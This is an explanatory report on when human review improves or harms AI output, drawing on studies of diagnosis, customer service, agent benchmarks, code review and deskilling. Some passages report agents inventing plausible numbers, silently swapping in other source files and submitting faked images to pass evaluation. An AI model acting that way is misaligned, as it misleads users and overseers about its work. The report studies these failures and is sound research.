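| AI accuracy | Right outputs for each wrong one | Highest spoil rate at which a 40% catch rate still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 17% |
| 89% | 8 | 5% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who never spoils correct AI output can't lower accuracy, however good the AI is. Spoil rates should be low where a reviewer can prove the output is wrong before changing it, as a programmer can with a failed test. They are probably higher where the reviewer must rely on an impression, such as whether a heartbeat sounds abnormal.

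Both rates can change as the AI improves. If reviewers pay less attention to a more reliable AI, and their catch rate drops to 20% while the spoil rate stays at 5%, the break-even point falls from 89% to 80%. But people who trust the AI more will also overrule it less often when it is right. If both rates halve, the break-even point stays at 89%, and review makes less difference, for better or worse.

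### When errors have different costs

Accuracy counts every error the same. If a wrong output that goes through costs L, a spoiled output costs S and the reviewer's time costs c, review is worthwhile when

(1 − a)·d·L > a·f·S + c

This is the earlier rule for when a check is worth the time, with a term added for spoiled outputs. If we ignore review time and assume an AI error does ten times as much damage as a spoiled output, the reviewer with a 40% catch rate and a 5% spoil rate helps until the AI is about 98.8% accurate.

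Reviewers with the same catch rate can also save very different amounts of time. Suppose 5 outputs in 100 are wrong, and four of these errors would each lose the company an hour, while the fifth would lose it 50 hours. A proofreader who catches two of the small errors saves 2 hours. An accountant who catches the large error and one small one has the same 40% catch rate but saves 51 hours. If each reviewer also spoils 5% of the 95 correct outputs, and each spoiled output loses an hour, each reviewer loses the company 4.75 hours. The company would then be better off without the proofreader. This could realistically happen if severe errors are harder to notice, as participants in Mittal and colleagues' study expected.

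Some reviewers can only block an output. Someone answering an approval prompt, for example, can refuse a payment but usually can't rewrite it. Let d and f now be the shares of wrong and right outputs that the reviewer blocks. If the AI is 95% accurate and the rates are the same as before, then out of 100 outputs the reviewer lets through about 90 right ones and 3 wrong ones, and blocks nearly 7. Accuracy among the outputs that go through rises from 95% to 96.8%, but fewer tasks get done correctly. To bring the number of correct tasks back to 95, whoever redoes the blocked tasks has to get about 70% of them right.

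The same rule about harms applies to blocking, with S as the harm of wrongly holding up a task. The people in Yan's simulated day of errands refused about 60% of unwanted actions and 6% of useful ones. If only one action in 200 were unwanted, people with the same rates would refuse about 20 useful actions for every unwanted one. That may be worthwhile if the unwanted action is deleting an inbox and a needless refusal adds only one click, but it isn't if the unwanted action is looking up a phone number.

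### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems are now old, and their accuracy doesn't show what a current agent can do. The comparison between cases in which the person was stronger and cases in which the AI was stronger is still useful.

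Vaccaro and colleagues compared each human-AI combination with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation.

| Experiments | Effect of combining (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
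| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The human-AI combinations beat people working alone, by a larger margin (g = 0.64). A company that compares its staff's performance before and after they get an AI assistant will therefore probably see an improvement, even if the AI would have done better alone.

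One of the experiments used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate on two of them. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which is worse than the AI by itself. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. With the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any of its mistakes.

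Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion over the AI's. This hypothesis fits the arithmetic well, because the knowledge that helps someone find an error should also stop them from changing a right answer.

The gain for creative work is less certain. It rests on only 34 of the 370 results and could be zero, although the difference from decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks suit human-AI combinations because these tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI does well. Another possible reason is that a person editing a draft can improve one paragraph and keep the rest, whereas a person choosing between two options must accept or reject the AI's answer. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release on the meta-analysis, gives answering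 questions in a chat as an example of creative work and diagnosing medical cases as an example of a decision. A single errand for an AI agent can include both kinds of work, such as writing to a hotel and choosing a fare.

The comparison with the better of the two is also strict, because it relies on hindsight. A manager choosing between a person and an AI in advance won't always pick the stronger one, and using both gives some protection against a wrong choice. The results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its opinion and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but with so few results the difference could easily be chance.

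### Learning when to trust the AI

Perhaps the participants did badly because they never had the chance to find out how good the AI was. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) examines this possibility by reanalyzing all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with such feedback.

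Humans and AI working together tended to do better than the stronger of the two alone when people got feedback (g = 0.12) and worse when they didn't (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the estimated gap between them, 0.34, has a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, combinations clearly did worse (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48), though this estimate uses only 24 results. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. That would explain why explanations made no significant difference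 on average in the original meta-analysis. A fluent explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing until the reader has seen a few such explanations turn out to be wrong.

None of the studies assigned people at random to get feedback or not, so something else about the studies that provided it could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues checked the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and none changed the direction of the results. In three studies with data on individual cases, they found that people learned to agree more with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

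Learning to agree with a better AI lowers the spoil rate and closes the gap between the combination and the AI alone. To beat the AI, people also have to recognise its errors, and a very accurate AI makes few for them to learn from. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong, a run of 30 has only a 14% chance of containing an error. Berger and colleagues point out that feedback also has to be prompt and accurate. A traveller finds out within days whether the hotel was quiet, but a company may not find out for years whether it chose the right supplier.

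### A stronger AI on the same cases

Medical diagnosis shows how quickly a task can move past the break-even point. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

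*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with older models, describes how the simulated cases work. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has access to the case file and reveals a finding only if the physician or AI asks for it specifically. If a test wasn't in the published case, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same care for the patient.

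Nori and colleagues tested earlier AI models on the same cases, and GPT-4o, now a very old model, got 49% right. Suppose a physician reviewing the AI's diagnoses would correct 30% of the wrong ones and change 10% of the right ones to wrong ones. The break-even point is then an AI accuracy of 75%. This physician would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49% to about 60%, but would lower MAI-DxO's from 83% to about 80%. Because the AI has improved, the same reviewing habits that used to help patients would now harm some of them.

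These two rates are invented, because the study tested physicians and the AI separately. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how well one can review the other, but it does indicate how hard the reviewer's job has become. If the physicians' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, a physician who can't tell which of their disagreements they are right about would improve on the AI only by being more accurate than it overall. Under the same assumption, physicians who are right 36% of the time can improve on an AI that is right 83% of the time only if they are almost nine times as likely to stand by their own diagnosis when they are right and the AI is wrong as when they are wrong and the AI is right. With GPT-4o, less than twice as likely would have been enough.

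A ratio of nine to one may be achievable, because recognising a correct diagnosis is often easier than thinking of it. Once someone has named a rare disease, a physician may see at once that it explains every symptom. But in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the physicians who listened to heartbeats gave up correct answers to follow wrong advice.

The comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage in some respects. They worked individually, without the specialists they would normally consult about such a case, and most patients don't have the kind of disease that a leading journal publishes as a diagnostic puzzle. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. With a gap that small, physicians need to be only about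 1.7 times as likely to insist on their diagnosis when they are right as when they are wrong to improve on the AI alone. According to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), the researchers emphasised that the study doesn't show physicians can be removed from diagnosis.

Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. That will test the AI outside a simulation, but not whether physicians improve on the AI when they review its work.

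### How much evidence it takes to drop review

A company that suspects its reviewers are no longer helping needs to know how often the AI is wrong before it lets work go out unchecked. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, work out how many expert evaluations it takes to find out. In the systems they study, one AI model writes an answer and a second model scores it between 0 and 1 and gives feedback. The first model can revise its answer for up to ten rounds. The company sets the passing score and the maximum number of rounds. Answers that pass go out without review, and a person handles the rest.

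To choose these settings, the company runs the system on pilot tasks and has experts check whether the answers that passed are correct. For each combination of settings, it calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the highest level it will tolerate, such as 5%. It approves the combination only if that probability is very small. Of the approved combinations, it picks the one that seems to release the most answers. If none qualifies, people keep handling everything. The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 90%, that the error rate among released answers is within the limit.

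45 right answers in a row would be enough to approve a single combination of settings, because an AI with a 5% error rate would do that less than 10% of the time. Testing many combinations at once makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the standard has to be stricter. With the 30 combinations in Cho and Sun's main test, 88 right answers in a row would be enough to approve one that allows all ten rounds.

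Real systems make some mistakes, and the number of evaluations needed grows quickly as their error rate approaches the tolerated limit. It rises with the inverse square of the margin between the two, so halving the margin quadruples the number of evaluations. In a simulation with a 10% limit, Cho and Sun's method needed 600 evaluations when the true error rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%. They also prove that no method can avoid this inverse-square growth, even one that strategically chooses which answers experts evaluate.

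Cho and Sun then tested their method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. After ten rounds, about 89% of the AI's answers were right, so releasing them all would have meant an error rate of about 11%, above the 5% limit. Releasing only answers that the second model had scored at least 0.90 or 0.95 several times in a row also exceeded the limit. This let through 77% to 87% of answers, with error rates between 5.7% and 8.2%. With 1,000 evaluations, Cho and Sun's method released 2.5% of answers on average, because in 27 of 30 trials it had too little evidence to approve any settings. With 5,000 evaluations, it released 24%, and 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

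Those 5,000 evaluations take a lot of expert time. If evaluating an answer takes an expert as long as handling a task, the company saves time overall only after about 20,700 tasks. That may suit a bank that answers thousands of similar questions a week, but hardly anyone could do it for their own travel bookings. The company also has to start again whenever the AI changes, because the guarantee covers only the system that the experts evaluated, on the same kind of task.

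The guarantee also assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct. In the financial test, Cho and Sun used the benchmark's answers and a corrected grading program instead of human experts, and checked the results against the original reports with help from Codex. Experts who have to find errors themselves will miss some. If they catch only 40%, a system that gets 10% of its answers wrong will seem to get 4% wrong, and with enough evaluations it will pass a test meant to keep errors below 5%. Poor reviewers can therefore wrongly conclude that a system doesn't need review.

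### What accuracy leaves out

A company may want a person to answer for a decision even if that person makes it slightly less accurate. A patient can ask a physician to explain a diagnosis, and can complain or sue if the explanation is poor. But this accountability is worth little if the physician only signs what the AI produced. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. That risk would give them a reason to accept a diagnosis they believe is wrong. This would lower both their spoil rate and their catch rate, and the hospital would get little from their review beyond a signature.

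Accuracy is also a poor measure of judgement calls. Suppose an agent books the cheapest flight that meets the request, and the traveller changes it to one that lands before dark. A researcher with an answer key would count the change as an error, even though the traveller got the trip they wanted. In medicine, even when a diagnosis is certain, the patient still has to decide how much discomfort to accept for a longer life.

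Very large losses can justify reviewing an AI that is almost never wrong. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains an error that wastes 10,000 hours of work, and a reviewer catches 40% of these errors but spoils 5% of correct outputs, wasting one hour each time. The reviewer would reduce accuracy from 99.99% to about 95%, yet save an average of 21 minutes per output, not counting their own time. Cho and Sun's method would miss this benefit because it counts every error the same. It would take about 23,000 correct outputs in a row just to show with 90% confidence that such errors occur less than once in 10,000 outputs.

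But a 40% catch rate is optimistic for an error this rare. Someone who reviews 20 outputs every working day would encounter one about every two years. If by then they catch only 5% of such errors, the expected saving is 3 minutes per output, and they lose just as much time by spoiling correct outputs.

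## What happens to quality when workplaces hand whole tasks to agents?

In August 2024, customer service workers on Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, began supervising an agent that chatted with some customers while the workers handled others themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 647 of these workers and 680,676 chats. The agent is now old, so its failure rate is a poor guide to current products, but workers may well still struggle to rescue chats when an agent fails.

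### Customer service at Taobao

For 17 days, 302 workers supervised the agent and 345 handled every chat themselves. The agent took only standardised requests, which made up about 6% of all chats. A worker could watch any of the agent's chats and take over at any time. Software also monitored the chats and called the worker in when a request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated.

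In the standardised chats, the agent cut the average duration by about 15%, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who got in touch again about the same problem within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, a rise that could be due to chance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on whether problems got solved. But their data are also compatible with a rise of about 5 percentage points, and the rise became statistically significant when they analysed the results by the hour instead of by the day.

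The workers' other chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. These chats far outnumbered the agent's, so the average rating across all chats didn't change significantly. A manager who looked only at that average would have missed how much less the agent's customers liked the service.

People took over from the agent in 65% of the chats it started. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish.

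| What happened in the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software called the worker in for a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software called the worker in because the customer was upset | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |
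| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The durations differ from those in the paper, which reads logarithmic coefficients as percentages. This hardly matters for small effects, but it turns the 48% fall in the last row into 64.6%.)

Takeovers for technical problems added time but did no measurable harm to the service. The customer had a question that the worker could answer and the agent couldn't. When the customer was upset, the worker also had to make up for a series of useless replies, because the software tended to detect frustration late in the chat. Workers also seem to have tried less hard with upset customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in other takeovers, and were less active in asking for information and offering solutions, though they showed just as much empathy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that workers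 make less effort when they think a customer is already lost.

Pay may have contributed. Workers could earn a quality bonus on their ordinary chats, but Alibaba paid for the standardised ones by volume alone, so being patient with an angry customer earned them nothing extra. But pay can't explain why they worked harder on technical problems, because the same rates applied.

Workers who took over unprompted generally did so earlier, while customers were only moderately annoyed, and lost less of the customer's goodwill. This suggests that timing matters but doesn't prove it, because the experiment randomised who worked with the agent but not when they stepped in. Workers chose which chats to take over and may have picked the ones they could save. The software selected customers who were already upset, some of whom would have been just as unhappy with a person. The comparison chats involved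 similar requests and customers but weren't limited to customers who became upset, so the agent probably didn't cause the whole 0.93-point gap.

Late takeovers also account for only a small part of the fall in ratings. When each row of the table is weighted by its share of chats, about two thirds of the fall comes from chats that nobody took over. These customers were no more likely to get in touch again, so the agent probably solved their problems about as often as a person would have. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the customers' lower ratings to the way the agent communicated. Supervisors can't easily prevent this, because a mildly dissatisfied customer gives them no signal to step in.

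### From 2025 to late 2026

A company can also give an agent the whole job and look only at the result. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested how good the results were with the agents of the time. They hired 48 professionals, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agent systems. Two were commercial products, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and two were versions of the open-source OpenHands running on different models.

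On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The professionals charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. If a company uses the $2.39 agent and pays a professional to redo 40% of the tasks, it saves money only if finding the failures costs less than about $12.50 per task.

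The agents' errors could be hard to find. One agent couldn't read images of bills, so it put made-up but plausible numbers in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another couldn't extract figures from the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched for reports online instead. In both cases the user would have received a finished file with nothing obviously missing.

The professionals could use any tools they liked, including AI. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who had it do the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time checking and debugging its output. The evidence for the slowdown is weak. Judging by the paper's percentages, the figure is based on about three pieces of work, and Wang, Shao and colleagues note that the people who automated whole tasks may have had less expertise.

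Findings about speed also go out of date quickly. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. But it could no longer measure the effect reliably, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided this problem by giving everyone an AI model and varying which one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The newer model therefore saved time at the same level of quality, though the pilot tested only one task.

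The Remote Labor Index shows how much better agents have become at doing whole jobs alone. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

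Some of the progress by July came from the software around the models. 新智元 reports that the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that plays a demanding client. This agent opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it accepts the work or the budget runs out, which was $150 per project for Fable 5.

At 41.3%, a company that sent all the work to its clients without review would still disappoint most of them. A reviewer who caught 40% of the bad work and spoiled 5% of the good work, the rates used earlier, would do far more good than harm at this level.

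An AI reviewer may be a poor substitute for a human one. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with AI ones, which overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and an evaluator could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. The AI evaluators still ranked the agents in roughly the right order, so they could help a company choose between two agents, but they would badly mislead it about whether the better one was good enough. Newer models may judge more accurately.

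Tests at Epoch AI, a research group, also show that AI models can do much of a job without doing it acceptably. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A report that meets two thirds of its requirements may need so much work that a colleague would rather start again.

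### What people add to an agent's work

In Tang, Zhou and colleagues' *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), experts who could use agents did much better than agents alone. The benchmark simulates the files, including old drafts and ambiguously named folders, of five employees such as a logistics manager and a researcher. A typical task might involve finding the latest of three reports and combining it with figures from a spreadsheet. On a set of 100 tasks, 20 experts with agents met 80.7% of the grading criteria. The best agent met about 60% on its own, and the 15 combinations of model and software averaged 45%.

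The agents' average fell from 51% on easy tasks to 36% on hard ones, while the experts did about equally well on both. Tang and colleagues think this is because people are good at seeing how files relate. But they didn't test experts without agents, so the agents may have helped the experts a lot, made no difference or even held them back. An AI model did the grading, which is a concern after the Remote Labor Index's experience with AI evaluators, although many of the criteria were specific, such as whether a total equalled a given number.

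A small test of PaperClaw, an agent system that writes research papers, suggests that people help most when the agent is stuck. In *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a paper the system wrote alone with one it wrote with a person's feedback. Both scored 7.0 out of 10 overall according to the text, but the table lists only 6.5 for the paper written alone. The paper written with feedback was clearer, but its scores for soundness and experimental rigour were no different. A draft from another run, which had stalled before producing any results, scored 3.0.

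Ye and colleagues conclude that human steering mainly improves the weakest runs. This is plausible because someone who notices that an experiment never ran can restart it, whereas improving a competent paper takes expertise in its subject. But the evidence is very thin. The two finished papers were on different topics, an AI model gave the scores, and the comparison includes no score for the stalled draft after a person helped with it. If the pattern holds, a company could get much of the benefit of supervision from people who only restart stalled work. Those people would have to notice that the work had stalled, though, which is harder when the agent has made up results than when the results are missing.

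### Twice as many code changes

Software companies keep records of who wrote and reviewed each code change, so researchers can follow what happens over months of real work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which someone usually reviews before merging it into the product.

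The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues estimate that AI contributed between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling. They can't be more precise because developers chose when to start using AI and because output rose for everyone in early 2026.

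The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, while people reviewed a smaller share of their colleagues' work.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by at least one other person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes more than tripled, so the number that no second person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. But people also commented on about two thirds more changes than before. The company had more reviewers and they did more reviewing in total, but code arrived faster than they could read it. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment.

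More code also didn't lead to a proportional increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) analysed the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved changes to the code). They worked on 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases.

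Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and launching apps. In their model, each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage that gives equal weight to code (A) and human effort (H), this means an output of

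Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output (Y) does too. Multiplying the code by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are just an example, and the full model has several stages. Under these assumptions, a company that wants to ship more software gains little from a faster agent unless it also adds reviewers or reduces the review needed.

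The extra software may not have been worth much to users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the three months after release hadn't risen on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The apps could be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which.

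### Do reverts measure quality?

Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Reverts are therefore a much better measure of failures that stop a product from working than of silent defects, such as a bill that ignores refunds. As He and colleagues acknowledge, reverts can miss defects, service incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

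The share of changes that developers revert could stay the same while quality drops sharply, if developers notice a smaller share of the defects. Suppose 4 of every 100 changes contain a serious defect and developers revert 2 of them. Then output doubles to 200 changes, the defect rate rises to 8%, and developers notice only a quarter of the defects. They now revert 4 of the 16 defective changes, which is still 2% of all changes, but the number of defects left in the product has risen from 2 to 12.

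These numbers are invented, but there is a hint of a similar pattern in the company's records. By April 2026, the increase in AI use accounted for an estimated 1.8-fold rise in all changes per developer, but a 2.6-fold rise in bug fixes. Because agents make repairs easier, developers may also ask for a fix where they would once have reverted the change. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes were for new defects or old ones. If agents were clearing a backlog of old bugs, the rise would be good news. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer who made it was no more likely to start a bug fix in the same project than a new feature, which is weak evidence against the theory that AI code was causing the extra fixes.

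The reverts make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, because people tend to notice broken software whether or not anyone reviewed the code. Detecting slow damage would require other measures, such as those that *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) tracks, including automated warnings about the code, how hard it is to follow and how much of it is duplicated. Earlier research on this is mixed. The work cited by He and colleagues includes studies in which AI tools made projects more complex, but also a controlled experiment in which developers found AI-assisted code no harder to build on.

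### Execution, approval and the choice of goal

Taking humans out of the loop can mean three different things. A company can stop having a person carry out the task, approve the result, or choose what the task is for. The workplaces and tests above combined these in different ways.

| Setting | Who chose the goal | Who did the work | Who approved the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | The customer | The agent, or the worker after a takeover | Nobody had to, but a worker could step in |
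| Remote Labor Index | The client | The agent | Human evaluators, for the purposes of the test |
| Software company | Managers and developers | Mostly AI | A second person reviewed 68% of changes |
| PaperClaw, running alone | A person chose the field, and the system the question | The system | The system decided when it had enough evidence |

Most of the evidence is about how well agents carry out tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent can replace the person who does the work, and a score of 100% wouldn't mean that clients could stop writing briefs. In the farming trial, analysts who used Claude Code made fewer serious mistakes than those who worked without it, but this doesn't support dropping human approval, because the analysts were still there to check the work.

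None of these studies isolates the effect of removing approval. Taobao introduced the agent and its supervisors together, so the experiment can't show what the agent would have done without supervision. At the software company, automated review spread to everyone at about the same time, leaving no comparable group of developers whose colleagues still reviewed everything. The company's revert rate stayed steady, which could mean that human approval had added little, or that removing it did damage that doesn't show up in reverts.

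Some organisations are dropping human sign-off or letting it lapse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, a share that had barely moved since early 2024. For changes with signs of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people account for much of it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of these people's changes even before agents were in use, so agents can't fully explain the low rate.

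Keeping people in charge of the goal doesn't guarantee that they'll choose a good one. The chief technology officer chose to count merged pull requests, and the developers delivered twice as many, but He and colleagues can't say how much the added code was worth. Developers presumably also chose most of the new apps that found no audience. When an app took months to build, people had to ask whether anyone wanted it. An agent removes much of that work, so a person who still formally chooses the goal may give the choice less thought.

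## Does delegating work erode the skill needed to supervise it?

People who hand work to an agent get less practice at doing it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this eventually makes them worse supervisors, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people's skills weaken until they can no longer do the work properly themselves, which makes them both less able to supervise the agent and more dependent on it.

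Mitchell and colleagues add that the AI itself may become harder to supervise. Developers train models partly on users' reactions. If tired or unskilled users approve whatever reads fluently, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues cite data for only some of these steps. Their evidence for weaker skills is a study of doctors who used AI to detect growths in the bowel. Their evidence for poorer supervision is research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. They present the training loop as a possibility and give no example of it happening. They also cite brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people writing essays with AI, but these are better evidence of effort during the task than of what people can do without the tool.

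If skills fade, the likely cause is that people have stopped doing the work, rather than that they now supervise it. Someone who supervises an agent in the morning and does the same kind of work by hand in the afternoon might lose no skill.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy of a skill the learner once had. The remedy is simple in principle, because the learner can start practising again. The loss is also fairly easy to detect, because earlier assessments show what the learner could do before.

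A decline in skill can't be measured in a junior lawyer who has delegated drafting since their first day, because there is no earlier score to compare. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that reviewing a legal document takes expertise that people used to gain by drafting. For example, an experienced lawyer notices that a memo has missed an important precedent because they once made the same mistake and somebody corrected them. Cline presents no data, but experiments with programmers support part of the argument.

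### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI tool marks suspicious spots on the screen, but it isn't an agent, because the doctor still does the whole examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021, the centres used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a decline remained after adjusting for patients'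 age and sex.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

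| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | AI off, during the months of use | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

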